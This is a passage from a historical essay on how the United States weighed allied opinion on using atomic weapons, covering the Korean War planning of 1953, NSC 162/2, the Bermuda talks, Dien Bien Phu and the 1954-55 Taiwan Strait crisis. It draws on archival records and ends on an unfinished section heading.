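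The next day Eden made two requests, which Arneson recorded in the State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953). The first was that the new administration publicly reaffirm the 1952 wording on joint decision over the British bases. Arneson told Dulles that the Defense Department had already agreed. Dulles immediately agreed too, asking for little more than changing "reaffirm" to "confirm".

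Eden then asked whether Eisenhower would give Churchill a personal assurance that he would consult Britain before deciding to use atomic weapons. He said Truman had given one to both Attlee and Churchill. Britain wanted no publicity for the promise and did not regard it as a veto. Arneson advised Dulles that Truman's private assurances had been personal at most and had never bound the American government. Eden accepted this and said a personal commitment was all he wanted.

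The request was for about the least that could be called consultation, but Dulles did not agree to it. He said the two governments should discuss whether to go to war, rather than the use of atomic weapons as such, and that the United States would wish to consult on situations that might lead to general war as far as time and circumstances permitted. He left the personal assurance to the president, then sent Eisenhower a paper explaining why he could and should refuse it. Eisenhower refused and reaffirmed only the commitment on the bases.

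According to the National Security Archive, both men regarded nuclear weapons as another kind of ammunition and opposed special restrictions on them, and neither would limit American freedom of action in war. They also worried that other NATO allies would find out and try to secure a veto of their own. This worry suggests that they expected even an unenforceable promise to have consequences. A president who broke such a promise would have had to explain himself to Churchill, and perhaps to others who had heard of it.

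Eden therefore came away with the commitment on the airfields and with nothing that covered Korea.

### "In the present state of world opinion"

On 30 March China proposed by radio that the armistice talks resume. The next day the council met all day on the budget with seven outside consultants, and the conversation turned to Korea. Eisenhower admitted there were few good tactical targets, but thought atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and moved the front to the "waist", the narrow part of the peninsula in North Korea. One of the consultants, Deane Malott, thought the United States ought to use a couple of atomic weapons.

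Eisenhower replied that perhaps the United States should use atomic weapons in Korea, but that the effect on its allies would be very serious, because they felt that they would be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. This exchange appears in the State Department's printed version of the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting* (1953). Eisenhower and Dulles agreed completely that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to go. Dulles conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the state of world opinion, but he wanted to make every effort to change that opinion. The printed version breaks off there. The full minutes add another reason for changing it, which is that the country was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use.

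Dulles wanted the taboo gone, so his admission that it still bound the United States is strong evidence that foreign opinion mattered at the time. But world opinion is broader than allied opinion, and both Dulles and Eisenhower treated it as an obstacle they could wear down rather than a reason to give up the idea of using atomic weapons.

At the same meeting Dulles listed the outposts around the Soviet bloc that the United States had to hold: Japan, Indochina, India, Pakistan, Iran and NATO. He warned that losing any one of them would set off a chain reaction leading to the loss of the rest. Eisenhower said that the country could not let Europe go Communist, and both men thought the United States could not withdraw a single division from there. Allied fears mattered to them partly because they thought the United States needed the allies' territory for its own defence.

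### NSC 147 and its six courses

On 2 April the council's Planning Board, which prepared its papers, circulated the analysis already quoted, known as NSC 147. NSC 147 did not take account of the new Chinese offer. It set out six ways to continue the war, in order of severity. Courses A, B and C kept the existing ban on attacking Manchuria and the rest of China, while D, E and F lifted it.

| Course | American action | Expected allied view | Would it need atomic weapons? (Joint Chiefs, May) |
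|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continue at the present level and build up the South Korean army | Most in favour; South Korea opposed | No |
| B | Step up ground operations | Reluctant agreement; some Asian states opposed | Possibly not |
| C | Major offensive to the waist of Korea | Opposed | Yes |
| D | Air attacks on China and a naval blockade, in stages, with more ground fighting if required | Strongly opposed, except South Korea and the Chinese Nationalists | Yes |
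| E | Offensive to the waist, with attacks on China and a blockade | As for D | Yes |
| F | Large-scale offensive to destroy the Communist armies and unify Korea, with attacks on China and a blockade | As for D | Yes |

The Planning Board thought that every course except A permitted atomic weapons but that none required them. On 13 May military briefers went further, telling the council that no operation outside Korea, meaning courses D, E and F, could be effective without the bomb. A week later the Joint Chiefs of Staff added C, because an advance to the waist would probably draw the war into Manchuria anyway. Their *Courses of Action in Connection with the Situation in Korea (Analysis)* advised against going beyond A or B without deciding at the same time to use atomic weapons on a large scale.

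An ally that opposed a wider war was now also opposing the use of atomic weapons, whether or not it knew. It might also agree to a wider war without realising that this included using them.

According to the Planning Board, Britain did not want to increase the risk of war with China or a world war, divert American resources from Europe, or provoke an attack on Hong Kong. Canada, Australia and New Zealand shared many of these concerns to varying degrees, and France also worried that China might intervene in Indochina. By contrast, President Syngman Rhee of South Korea denounced any armistice that left the country divided, and the board expected his government to favour the two most drastic courses. The board judged that courses D, E or F would severely strain the Western alliance, and possibly break it, if the Americans started them, but that the allies would react quite differently if the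 Communists first launched a large offensive.

The board thought that using the bomb "without the concurrence in advance of our major allies" would do political damage. It also thought that merely asking the allies might lose the United States their support for its armistice terms. Eisenhower's ruling in February had avoided the danger of asking, but it risked greater political damage later if he ever ordered the bomb's use.

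### Allied troops and unpaid bills

The National Security Council took up the paper on 8 April and put off choosing, because the Communists now seemed to want an armistice. Dulles thought the United States could get a better one. He would have liked to tell the Communists that there would be no armistice unless they divided Korea at the waist instead of at the 38th parallel. He admitted that it would be very hard to reopen the agreed terms, because the allies were "desperately anxious" to see the fighting stop. Eisenhower objected that the American people would never stand for calling off an armistice and going back to war. The council decided to leave the armistice text unchanged and make clear that the armistice might lapse if no political settlement followed. Allied opinion probably helped to moderate American demands, though Eisenhower emphasized opinion at home.

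The allies had more influence over debt collection than over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States supplied their contingents in Korea and was supposed to be repaid. By the end of 1952 it had advanced about $207 million and received about $42 million. Britain had paid $300,000 of the $43.4 million it owed. Bradley told the council that it would be little less than catastrophic if any country withdrew its forces because Washington insisted on payment. The contingents were small and their value was largely political, but the possibility of losing even one was enough to persuade the council not to press for the money.

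### Smith's forecast and Eisenhower's reply

On 6 May Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether four airfields that the Communists were trying to restore in North Korea might be suitable for testing an atomic bomb. He said he had become convinced that the United States had to consider the bomb "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Bradley doubted that any of the airfields was a useful target. Walter Bedell Smith, the Under Secretary of State, thought the allies might even welcome Course F if it brought a quick victory. Eisenhower asked for a military briefing on all six courses, with a clear statement of how each would affect relations with other countries.

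On 13 May, General John Hull, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, told the National Security Council that Korea had no good strategic targets and that atomic weapons would have to be used in large numbers to be effective. Eisenhower wondered whether they might be cheaper than conventional shells against the dugouts in the Korean hills, given the cost of shipping ammunition from the United States. His generals were more doubtful than he was about using the bomb inside Korea, but keener to use it outside.

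Smith, standing in for Dulles, was not much worried about the allies as long as the war stayed in Korea. If the United States chose D, E or F on its own initiative, he expected they might refuse to take part and might withdraw their troops from the United Nations Command, but that many would climb back on the "victorious bandwagon" if the Americans won quickly. Eisenhower asked what such a bold policy would do to NATO and the arrangements in Europe. Smith said they would probably "all fall to pieces temporarily", but that the United States could rebuild them if the operation succeeded and there was no global war.

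Smith spoke for the State Department on allied opinion, and he used it to argue for the course the allies would like least. His reassurance that the alliance could be rebuilt depended on quick success and a limited war. Yet in the same briefing he told the council that Soviet intervention was probable and general war a real possibility. If he was right, those conditions were unlikely to hold.

Eisenhower was not reassured. He said many Europeans thought global war would be worse than surrender to Communism because it would obliterate European civilisation. He argued that the United States desperately needed to keep these outposts of its national defence and did not want its allies to desert it. He also said relations with Britain had recently been at their worst since 1945, and Smith conceded that they were "not good".

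Of the council's discussions that spring, this one comes closest to showing allied leverage over the bomb. Eisenhower named what the United States needed from the Europeans and what actions might cause it to lose this. No ally had made a threat, and none knew enough about the plans to make one. Eisenhower was responding to a withdrawal that he and Smith imagined, so the allies' influence depended entirely on how the Americans expected them to behave. The two men disagreed about how much this prospect mattered.

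### The plan of 20 May

A week later the Joint Chiefs recommended a combination of D, E and F, with air and naval attacks on China and an offensive to the waist of Korea. They wanted to begin with maximum surprise and make extensive use of atomic bombs. The risks they listed included the loss of some allies in Korea and damage to relations with others, such as those in NATO.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's list of preparations included getting as many of the countries fighting in Korea as possible to agree to "offensive military measures". The Chiefs apparently wanted allied agreement but did not consider it essential, since "as many as possible" allows for refusals. This item also did not mention atomic weapons. The item before it, obtaining authority to use them, concerned only the president.

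On 20 May, Eisenhower summed up their advice for the National Security Council, saying that stronger action in Korea would mean widening the war and using the atomic bomb. The members then discussed the allies' reluctance. Eisenhower wanted to start at once to "infiltrate these ideas" into allied minds, quietly and informally, because the allies would be more likely to accept the plan if it did not surprise them. Smith said he had begun. He had just told the ambassadors of Britain and the Dominions that the United States could not accept an indefinite stalemate if the talks broke down. According to the minutes, he had not mentioned the bomb.

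Eisenhower's proposal stopped short of asking the allies for their views before the council adopted a plan, and he was anxious to keep the Joint Chiefs' report among the people in the room. He did ask whether he should discuss the plan informally with Churchill and the French prime minister, René Mayer, if he met them soon. The conversation drifted to who should call an international conference, and Eisenhower wondered aloud whether Churchill's judgment was failing. Gleason recorded no decision to tell either man.

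The council agreed that if conditions required "more positive action" in Korea, it should adopt the Joint Chiefs' course as a general guide. It asked the State Department for a paper on the consequences abroad and deferred the rest. This was well short of an order to use the bomb. Eisenhower asked when preparations should start for an operation in, say, May 1954, and Bradley answered that some had to begin at once, including supplying ammunition, which would cut deliveries planned for NATO. But a week after Eisenhower had spoken of needing the Europeans, the council endorsed the plan most likely to make them desert the United States, despite that risk.

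Japan was the ally Eisenhower worried about most that day. He said his one great anxiety, always in the back of his mind, was that the Soviet air force might attack its almost defenceless cities. General Collins, the army's chief of staff, told him there was no clear answer, and that the South Korean ports of Pusan and Inchon were also very favourable targets. Eisenhower later described Soviet intervention as his only real worry.

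Eisenhower was thinking about what Soviet bombers could do to Japan, which is different from responding to Japanese pressure. According to the minutes, nobody mentioned a request or warning from Tokyo, or any base or help that Japan might refuse. His concern was probably both humane and strategic, since Dulles had put Japan among the vital outposts. The Japanese government could not use that concern as leverage if it did not know of the plan. It also could not rely on the concern lasting, because better air defences or a weaker Soviet air force would have removed Eisenhower's reason for restraint even if Japanese wishes stayed the same. On 20 May he favoured speed as the remedy, because he thought that the quicker the Americans mounted the operation, the less likely the Soviet Union was to intervene.

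### What the armistice leaves unknown

By 8 June the negotiators had agreed on what to do with the prisoners, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Korea, Volume XV, Part 1*. Rhee then released North Korean prisoners on his own authority, which suspended the talks, but the two sides concluded the armistice on 27 July. Rhee was the only ally who openly obstructed American policy that summer, and he did so to prevent peace. Washington had already offered to negotiate a mutual security pact with him.

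The conditions for the May plan therefore never arose. Historians dispute whether American threats helped bring about the armistice. In June, the CIA (1953) judged that the Communists had been working towards a compromise on the prisoners since June 1952, before Eisenhower was elected.

Eisenhower had shown more interest in the bomb than some of his generals and more worry about the allies than Smith, so the minutes can support either guess about whether he would have used it if the talks had failed. In December, after the armistice, he told Churchill that he would answer a deliberate breach with atomic strikes on military targets, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*. But such retaliation would have been easier to defend to the allies than an American offensive to end a stalemate.

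It is also unclear what the allies would have done. Smith expected them to withdraw their contingents and come back after a quick victory, but they might have protested and stayed because they needed American troops in Europe.

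## European fears of Soviet retaliation, October 1953 to 1954

On 30 October 1953, three months after the Korean armistice, Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a statement of basic security policy. In it, the National Security Council (1953) stated that in any hostilities the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Eisenhower had pressed that view on his advisers since the spring, and it now applied everywhere. The council told officials to keep the policy secret and to seek the understanding and approval of friendly countries when feasible. Where the United States needed an ally's consent to use these weapons from bases on the ally's territory, officials were to obtain it promptly and in advance.

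An ally that consents in advance gives up much of its power to stop a mission. It can no longer simply withhold its agreement, and would have to take back its word in the middle of a crisis.

The council wanted such promises because American bombers still needed foreign airfields. It wrote that the United States could not meet its defence needs "even at exorbitant cost" without allies, and that its power to retaliate would depend on bases in allied countries for the foreseeable future. It added that host nations would accept the risks only if they were convinced that doing so best served their own security.

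British ministers had good reason to hesitate, because the airfields that helped protect Britain also made it a target. The United States would gain most from a successful atomic strike in Korea or China, but if the strike brought the Soviet Union into the war, Britain would probably suffer first.

The council noted that many Europeans feared American policy in the Far East might involve them in a general war, and it warned that such attitudes could endanger the coalition. It also worried that allies who doubted America's will to resist Soviet aggression would be tempted by neutrality. American officials had to convince Europeans that they would use the bomb to defend Europe, without seeming too ready to use it elsewhere.

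When the National Security Council (1953) adopted the policy on 29 October, its members argued mostly about the budget and bringing American troops home from Europe. Eisenhower insisted on giving priority to retaliatory striking power because he thought deterring a war was more important than winning one. But relying more on bombers and less on soldiers made the European airfields more valuable. The members also briefly discussed consulting Britain about nuclear use, although Jones found that the State Department left out every reference to the subject when it published the minutes in the early 1980s.

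### Churchill at Bermuda

Eisenhower, Churchill and the French prime minister, Joseph Laniel, met in Bermuda from 4 to 8 December with their foreign ministers, Dulles, Eden and Georges Bidault. Soon after arriving, Eisenhower told Churchill that he planned to answer a deliberate breach of the Korean armistice with atomic strikes. Churchill "quite accepted this", according to the State Department's record, which Dulles drafted. He added that he could now tell Parliament that he had been consulted in advance and had agreed. But Eisenhower had only told him what the United States expected to do and had not asked for his view.

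Jones cites a minute that Eden sent Churchill the same day. Eden evidently objected, because Churchill was more cautious by the next morning. Churchill and Eisenhower met again on 5 December with Lord Cherwell and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss wrote in *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic Weapons* (1953) that Churchill worried that using the bomb in Korea might start a wider war with the Soviet Union and lead to the destruction of London. Eisenhower replied that if the Communists renewed the war, the United States could not again accept limits that kept it from attacking air bases, supplies and troops beyond the battlefield.

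Churchill objected to how the Americans might use the bomb, and in the same conversation he asked Eisenhower to restore the close atomic cooperation of the Second World War. Eisenhower was sympathetic, but explained that American law restricted what information he could share.

Dulles set down the British view in a separate memorandum, which the State Department also printed. Churchill and Eden thought American thinking was several years ahead of British thinking, and that British thinking was ahead of the rest of the world's. If an attack came somewhere that allowed some delay, they wanted the United States to hold back its atomic weapons at first and let public opinion develop, which they expected to happen quickly. This left open using the weapons later.

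On 6 December Churchill wrote to Eisenhower about the draft of the atomic energy speech the president was to give at the United Nations two days later. He called it a great pronouncement but mentioned his reservations "in the light of our exposed position". He wrote that he was sure "the fate of friends and allies" would never be absent from Eisenhower's mind.

Back in Washington, Dulles told the National Security Council (1953) on 10 December that the British and French had shown "very stubborn resistance" to any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists resumed the war in Korea. Eisenhower interrupted to say that Churchill had opposed using them in or near Korea unless the allies in the United Nations agreed beforehand. Dulles then described Churchill's fear of worldwide revulsion and the British people's fear that the Soviet Union would retaliate against their cities. According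 to the minutes, neither man mentioned that Churchill had accepted the plan on the first day.

Eisenhower added that in their last talk Churchill had seemed to worry less about the United States using the weapons than about it announcing that it would. He summed up Churchill's view as "let us plan to use these weapons if necessity arose", but not talk about the plans.

Churchill may have held this last position all along, and raised objections in the middle of the week because Eden pressed him to. Or he may have decided that he could not change Eisenhower's mind and would gain more by keeping his goodwill. The American accounts all come from men who wanted British agreement, so they may make Churchill sound more accommodating than he was. His letter of 6 December is better evidence of what he was willing to say himself. In it he neither accepted the American plan nor claimed a right to stop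 it.

The British gained little in practice, because Eisenhower adjusted how he presented the policy but did not change it. Dulles told the council that the United States had not renounced its right to use atomic weapons if the Soviets forced a war on it. Eisenhower accepted that announcing the policy would clash with his speech, which he thought had encouraged the smaller nations, and he suggested that the American and British Chiefs of Staff continue the discussion.

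### The hydrogen bomb and Dulles's statement to NATO

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. The bomb was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests, according to an American disarmament chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. British ministers cared what Nehru thought, and Dulles complained in May that they were trying hard to please him.

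American estimates of Soviet strength were rising too. *Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956* (National Security Council, 1954), a supplement to the 1953 policy, compared intelligence estimates from two successive years. In 1953 analysts estimated the total explosive power of the Soviet stockpile at 6 megatons, equivalent to six million tons of TNT. In 1954 they estimated it at 25 megatons and expected it to reach 172 by 1959, even if Soviet scientists used only designs they had already tested. These figures were alarming for a small, crowded country within easy reach of Soviet bombers.

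Admiral Arthur Radford, who had succeeded Bradley as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, dined with Churchill on 26 April. Churchill spoke at length about the atomic threat to Britain and said it required the utmost caution in the Far East. He thought only a personal conversation between Eisenhower, the Soviet leader Georgy Malenkov and himself could settle the world's big problems. Radford reported this to the National Security Council (1954) three days later. He could not tell whether Churchill was acting out of conviction, real fear of attack, or fear that the British people would reject a stronger policy. Dulles was more certain, and cabled that the prospect of atomic attack had "badly frightened" the British.

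It is hard to say how much of this fear came from the new weapon. In December, three months before the Bikini test, Churchill had already spoken of the destruction of London. The test probably strengthened an existing fear and made it harder for any British government to tell voters that a war in Asia would not spread.

Dulles asked the European allies to accept the bomb as an ordinary weapon just after their people had learned what a hydrogen bomb could do. On 23 April he told a restricted meeting of NATO ministers in Paris that atomic weapons "must now be treated as in fact having become conventional". He quoted the sentence months later in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1954). He was following the instruction in NSC 162/2 to seek allied approval of the policy.

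*NAC Meeting April 23* (1954), by John Hughes, the American representative at NATO, summarises that day's plenary session on consultation. Canada proposed that members discuss new policies with their allies before deciding on them, especially policies for areas outside NATO, and the ministers accepted its resolution. The American speaker replied that the United States had security treaties with more than twenty nations, and that if it completed every consultation it might never respond to an emergency. Norway was also cautious, because it did not want NATO to take on commitments beyond those that national parliaments had approved in the treaty. France said that NATO was a defence community and not a political forum.

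The Canadian resolution gave the smaller allies a better claim to be heard on Asia, but no right of consent. In its reply, Washington made clear that it would decide how much time there was to hear them.

### Dien Bien Phu

By then the French army was losing its war in Indochina against the Vietminh, the Communist-led independence movement. In late April Radford estimated that 40,000 Vietminh had surrounded fewer than 10,000 French troops at Dien Bien Phu, a fortress in north-western Vietnam. On 4 April Laniel and Bidault had informally asked for strikes by American carrier aircraft. Around the time of the NATO meeting Bidault showed Dulles a message in which General Henri Navarre, the French commander, warned that the fortress would fall within 48 hours without an American air strike.

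Dulles wanted a coalition first. In mid-April he visited London and Paris and got agreement to examine a collective defence of Southeast Asia. He then invited the ambassadors of nine nations to a meeting, but on 18 April the British ambassador told Dulles that Eden had forbidden him to attend. Dulles hid the disagreement by inviting the sixteen nations that had fought on the American side in Korea. A week later, after a cabinet meeting, the British refused to join or plan for any military action in Indochina until the Geneva Conference on Korea and Indochina had ended.

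Fear of atomic retaliation was only one of Britain's reasons for opposing intervention in Indochina. The British Chiefs of Staff told Radford that intervention risked widening the war and would need many ground troops, and they were confident they could hold Malaya whatever happened in Indochina. Churchill said the British people had been willing to let India go, so they would not be interested in holding Indochina for France.

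On the morning of 29 April Eisenhower told reporters that the British had had nothing whatever to do with American decisions on helping the French. But in the National Security Council that day, he said he did not see how the United States could intervene with France as its only partner. It would need to act with other nations, and at the request of the Associated States, the governments of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia that France had set up within its empire.

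Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid programme, wanted the United States to go into southern Indochina alone if necessary. Eisenhower thought this would mean a general war with China, and perhaps with the Soviet Union, which the Americans would have to fight without their allies. When Stassen appealed to American leadership, Eisenhower replied that a leader without allies and associates was "just an adventurer like Genghis Khan".

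Vice President Richard Nixon complained that doing no more would in effect give Britain a veto over American action in Southeast Asia. He favoured going ahead without the British, and without the Australians too if they refused. Eisenhower said he would agree and put the proposal to Congress if he could be sure the French would stay and fight. Smith suggested some Asian states might join in Britain's place. Eisenhower had hoped for such an arrangement until Australia pulled back. The council decided to keep organising a regional group despite the British refusal.

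Eisenhower therefore made allied participation a condition of intervening, but did not insist on Britain. Congress had set a similar condition, rejecting combat assistance without assured allied support. On 6 May, Dulles told the National Security Council (1954) that the United States might well consider armed intervention without the British if Australia's government won re-election that month and France had a government able to negotiate. He hoped that Australia and New Zealand would then persuade Britain to follow. But he thought China was much more likely to intervene openly if Britain stayed out, so a coalition without Britain would have carried more risk.

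Several of Eisenhower's other conditions remained unmet. The Associated States had not asked for American forces. France had not discussed Dulles's terms, which included genuine independence for those states, a larger American role in training their armies and a promise to stay in the fight. Eisenhower was also "frightened to death" of having American divisions scattered all over the world. Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May, the day after the council's second discussion. Britain's refusal closed the quickest route to intervention, but even if Eden had sent his ambassador to the meeting, the fortress would probably have fallen without American help.

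Losing allies could also have made Eisenhower less restrained. He told Stassen that before committing several divisions to Indochina, he would want to ask whether it would be better to launch a world war. If the allies were going to fall away anyway, he said, it might be better to strike the biggest obstacle, meaning the Soviet Union, "with all the power we had". He was partly making the point that fighting one small war after another made no sense. Still, the remark points to a weakness in allied leverage, because a president who believes he has already lost his allies has less reason to consider their wishes.

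### French requests and the question of atomic use

Britain and France had both resisted the automatic use of atomic weapons at Bermuda, but by April they wanted almost opposite things. The French had an army in danger and were asking for American bombing. General Paul Ely, the chairman of the French Chiefs of Staff, admitted to Radford that a strike could have no direct bearing on Dien Bien Phu, but he wanted one before the fortress fell for its psychological effect. He hinted that a refusal could have severe consequences for Franco-American relations.

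This was an attempt to use leverage to obtain American force, and it failed. The French government was too divided to use that leverage effectively. The American ambassador in Paris believed that Laniel and Bidault had never told their full cabinet about the request. Many French politicians also feared that bringing in other countries would limit France's freedom to negotiate at Geneva, where they hoped to find a way out of the war.

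The British refusal is weak evidence that allies restrained American nuclear use, because the intervention it obstructed was conventional. The French requests that Dulles described to the council were for air strikes, and in the published minutes of 29 April and 6 May nobody proposed using an atomic bomb on the Vietminh. Officials did discuss the idea elsewhere. On 30 April Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, sent Smith a memorandum that raised the possibility of lending France an atomic weapon, but nothing came of it. Jones cites the memorandum along with a note on Eisenhower's views.

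Bidault later claimed that Dulles had offered him atomic weapons. Dulles replied in August that he was "totally mystified", since American law forbade such an offer and his notes contained no mention of it. He wondered whether Bidault was thinking of his statement to NATO about atomic weapons becoming conventional. This is plausible, because Dulles made that statement in Paris while Bidault was pleading for air strikes. On this evidence, officials discussed using atomic weapons at Dien Bien Phu, but Eisenhower never came close to ordering it.

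Churchill's refusal is relevant here because an American intervention might have led to nuclear war. Dulles believed that open intervention would probably bring in China, with a strong possibility of general war, and under NSC 162/2 American commanders would have treated atomic weapons as available in that war. Although the joint decision of 1952 gave Churchill no say over an American bomb dropped in Asia, he could decide whether British forces joined a war that might lead to one, and he refused before any intervention began. His refusal may have lowered the risk of nuclear war, but it did not stop a nuclear strike, since nobody had ordered one.

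### Washington prepares to act without allies

Britain and France continued to seek limits on nuclear weapons. On 11 June they proposed at the United Nations that states regard themselves as prohibited from using them except in accordance with the UN Charter. The United States supported the plan, according to the ICAAD chronology. This support conceded little, because the Charter permits self-defence.

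A pause in nuclear testing was harder for Washington to accept. Dulles told the National Security Council (1954) on 23 June that he and his colleagues had wanted to recommend one but could not. He argued that as long as the United States opposed special treatment for atomic weapons, it had to avoid any position that set them apart as morally bad. The United States also wanted to resume testing after January 1956.

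Eisenhower agreed, but challenged the assumption that the United States should oppose abolishing atomic weapons unless other weapons were abolished too. He said he would be the first to endorse a certain way to abolish them, if he knew of one, because the United States could defeat the Soviet Union in any other kind of war. He dismissed the morality of using them as insignificant. He was worried about the threat of surprise attack, which had left the United States frightened at the prospect of war for the first time in its history. Dulles remarked that abolition would greatly help with the allies. Eisenhower's interest in abolition was briefly close to the Europeans', but it came from his concern about the vulnerability of American cities.

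Meanwhile, the council's planners had prepared a study, *Tentative Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956* (1954), for the National Security Council's meeting the next day. Churchill and Eden arrived in Washington for talks the day after that. In the revised guidelines, adopted in August, the council recognised that the allies were becoming more cautious as Soviet nuclear power grew. It expected Soviet leaders to notice this too, and to feel freer to take local military action. One phrase, in square brackets probably because the drafters disagreed about it, limited this prediction to situations where the allies were likely to act "as a brake on the United States".

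The council drew two conclusions that were unwelcome to the Europeans. The first was that the United States should become more self-sufficient in conducting nuclear attacks, while still trying to keep its overseas bases. The council warned that an important part of these bases might become useless in a general war, because the Soviet Union had destroyed them or the host governments had given in to atomic blackmail. The second conclusion was that European allies should have less influence over American policy in the Pacific than in the Atlantic.

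The guidelines still told officials to preserve the alliances, by persuasion and compromise if possible. But the United States was to act independently of its major allies when the advantage clearly outweighed the danger of lasting damage to the alliances. When action was clearly necessary to American security, allied reluctance "should not inhibit" the United States from preventing Communist territorial gains, including by using nuclear weapons. The council noted that allies might well come round after the United States had acted, as Smith had argued in May 1953.

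In December 1954 Dulles and Radford wanted the United States to remain free to decide on its own to use atomic weapons if its forces were threatened. According to a White House (1954) memorandum, Eisenhower agreed and said that if American forces were to stay in Europe, "we must and will retain the freedom" to initiate the use of these weapons. European governments badly wanted those forces to stay, which made it hard for them to refuse this condition.

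## Asian and Pacific allies in the Taiwan Strait crises, 1954–1958

American officials soon had reason to apply the August 1954 guidelines, which gave European allies less say in the Pacific. On 3 September Chinese Communist artillery opened fire on Quemoy, one of the offshore islands that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada were among the allies who objected most to a war over these islands, and the last three had a stronger claim than Britain to be heard about the Pacific. Chiang, also an ally, wanted the Americans to fight.

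### Why Washington tied the islands to Taiwan

The United States had protected Taiwan since June 1950, when Truman sent a fleet to the Taiwan Strait. Defending the offshore islands was much harder to justify. Dulles called them "a bunch of rocks", according to Kelly's *A Horrible Dilemma in the Taiwan Straits*. On 12 September he told the National Security Council that they presented a "horrible dilemma", because the United States had to either risk war with China or let its ally suffer a humiliating defeat. Eisenhower said that "Quemoy is not our ship", and that defending it would lead to war with China.

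Admiral Radford wanted to commit the United States to defending Quemoy and Matsu, the two main island groups, with tactical atomic weapons if necessary. The heads of the navy and air force also favoured defending the islands. But General Ridgway, now head of the army, thought Quemoy had no substantial connection with the defence of Taiwan, and Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, saw no good reason to fight for "doggoned little islands".

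The chiefs had some geographical arguments for holding the islands, which blocked two natural harbours and could serve as a staging area for attacks on the mainland, but the argument about morale was stronger. Kulacki, in *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), reports that all the Joint Chiefs agreed that the islands were not necessary to the defence of Taiwan. But Chiang had sent a disproportionate share of his forces there, including his best-trained soldiers, and hoped to use the islands as footholds for reconquering China. If he lost them, he would also lose much of his army, and his followers might stop believing they would ever go home. By February 1955 Eisenhower thought that surrendering Quemoy and Matsu could bring down Chiang's government.

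The case for atomic weapons rested on the islands' location. Communist batteries and airfields were only a few miles away, so any serious defence meant striking the mainland. The chiefs explained this most fully in 1958. General Maxwell Taylor, then head of the army, said that experience in Korea suggested conventional fire could harass dug-in guns but only nuclear fire could destroy them. General Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that every Defense Department study had found that only small atomic weapons could stop an all-out assault.

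The Americans were preparing for an attack that Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, apparently did not intend to make. Drawing on Chinese and Soviet archives, Kulacki finds that Mao told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev he would not attack Taiwan while American forces were there. Mao thought it might take three or four years to prepare to seize Quemoy and Matsu, and he wanted to keep up the tension to bring the United States to the negotiating table. The allies did not know this either, but they doubted that the islands were worth a war, and Eisenhower had at first agreed.

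### Britain's terms

Eden told Dulles on 17 September 1954 that the offshore islands had "no conceivable strategic importance" and that Chiang should withdraw his troops. The two men nevertheless planned a United Nations resolution, codenamed Oracle, that would call for a ceasefire. New Zealand would propose it, because it had a temporary seat on the Security Council and was too small to seem threatening. Dulles hoped the resolution would bring British and American policy in Asia closer together.

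The plan gave Britain leverage because it could withhold its support. In December the United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang that covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but left unclear whether it covered the offshore islands. Dulles then told the British ambassador, Sir Roger Makins, that the Americans were willing to commit themselves privately to defending Quemoy and Matsu, even with nuclear weapons. By Kelly's account, Eisenhower wrote to Churchill that a dozen atomic bombs on vital installations could paralyse China. Eden refused to go ahead with Oracle unless the United States gave up the idea of defending Quemoy.

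In January 1955 Communist forces attacked the Tachens, islands some 200 miles north of Taiwan, and captured nearby Ichiang. Eisenhower did not want to fight for the Tachens and pressed Chiang to evacuate them. Chiang was furious, and in return for the evacuation he extracted a promise that the United States would defend Quemoy and Matsu. When Dulles told Makins that the United States would help defend Quemoy, Makins replied the next day that the British Cabinet disliked even a "provisional guarantee".

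Kelly writes that Dulles then backed down and agreed to revive Oracle instead of making the commitment. Yet Kelly and Kulacki both report that Chiang had received a private promise. In February, Dulles was still telling the Australians that the United States had been "reluctantly compelled" to favour defending the islands. The British objection seems to have discouraged an open guarantee without ending the private one. The objection also had little effect on the crisis, because China refused to join the United Nations debate.

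The Commonwealth prime ministers met in London from 31 January to 8 February and agreed that Chiang should leave the islands. Eisenhower complained to Churchill that the British did not fully understand the Communists' "constant pressing on the Asian frontier". In his reply in mid-February, Churchill accepted that the United States should protect Taiwan, but he thought Chiang deserved the use of the American shield, not the American sword. He also warned that his government could not justify a war for the coastal islands to the British people. He appealed to Eisenhower as an old friend and claimed no right to decide the matter. But his government also withdrew its support for Oracle, and without that support Washington had no realistic hope of a United Nations settlement.

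Eden was blunter, telling Dulles on 26 February that a further decline in Nationalist morale was "preferable to breaking up the alliance". Kelly takes this to mean that Britain would not support the United States if it fought for the islands. In December, Eden had rebuked a British minister in New York for giving the impression that Britain would automatically join a war over Taiwan itself.

Britain's strongest means of pressure was still its airfields. Fourteen months earlier at Bermuda, Sir Pierson Dixon of the Foreign Office had wanted the Americans to promise to consult Britain before deciding to use nuclear weapons. According to Jones's *Targeting China* (2008), he wrote that without such a promise Britain should seriously consider asking them to remove their bases. Strategic Air Command still needed those bases for its B-47 bombers. No minister appears to have put Dixon's idea to the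 Americans, then or during the crisis over the islands. Removing the bombers would have weakened Britain's defence and been an extreme response to a quarrel over Quemoy.

The British instead kept writing. The State Department's *The Taiwan Strait crisis* lists, among other papers, a memorandum that Makins handed to Dulles on 16 March, two messages from Eden later that month, and another letter from Eisenhower to Churchill.

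### Australia and New Zealand

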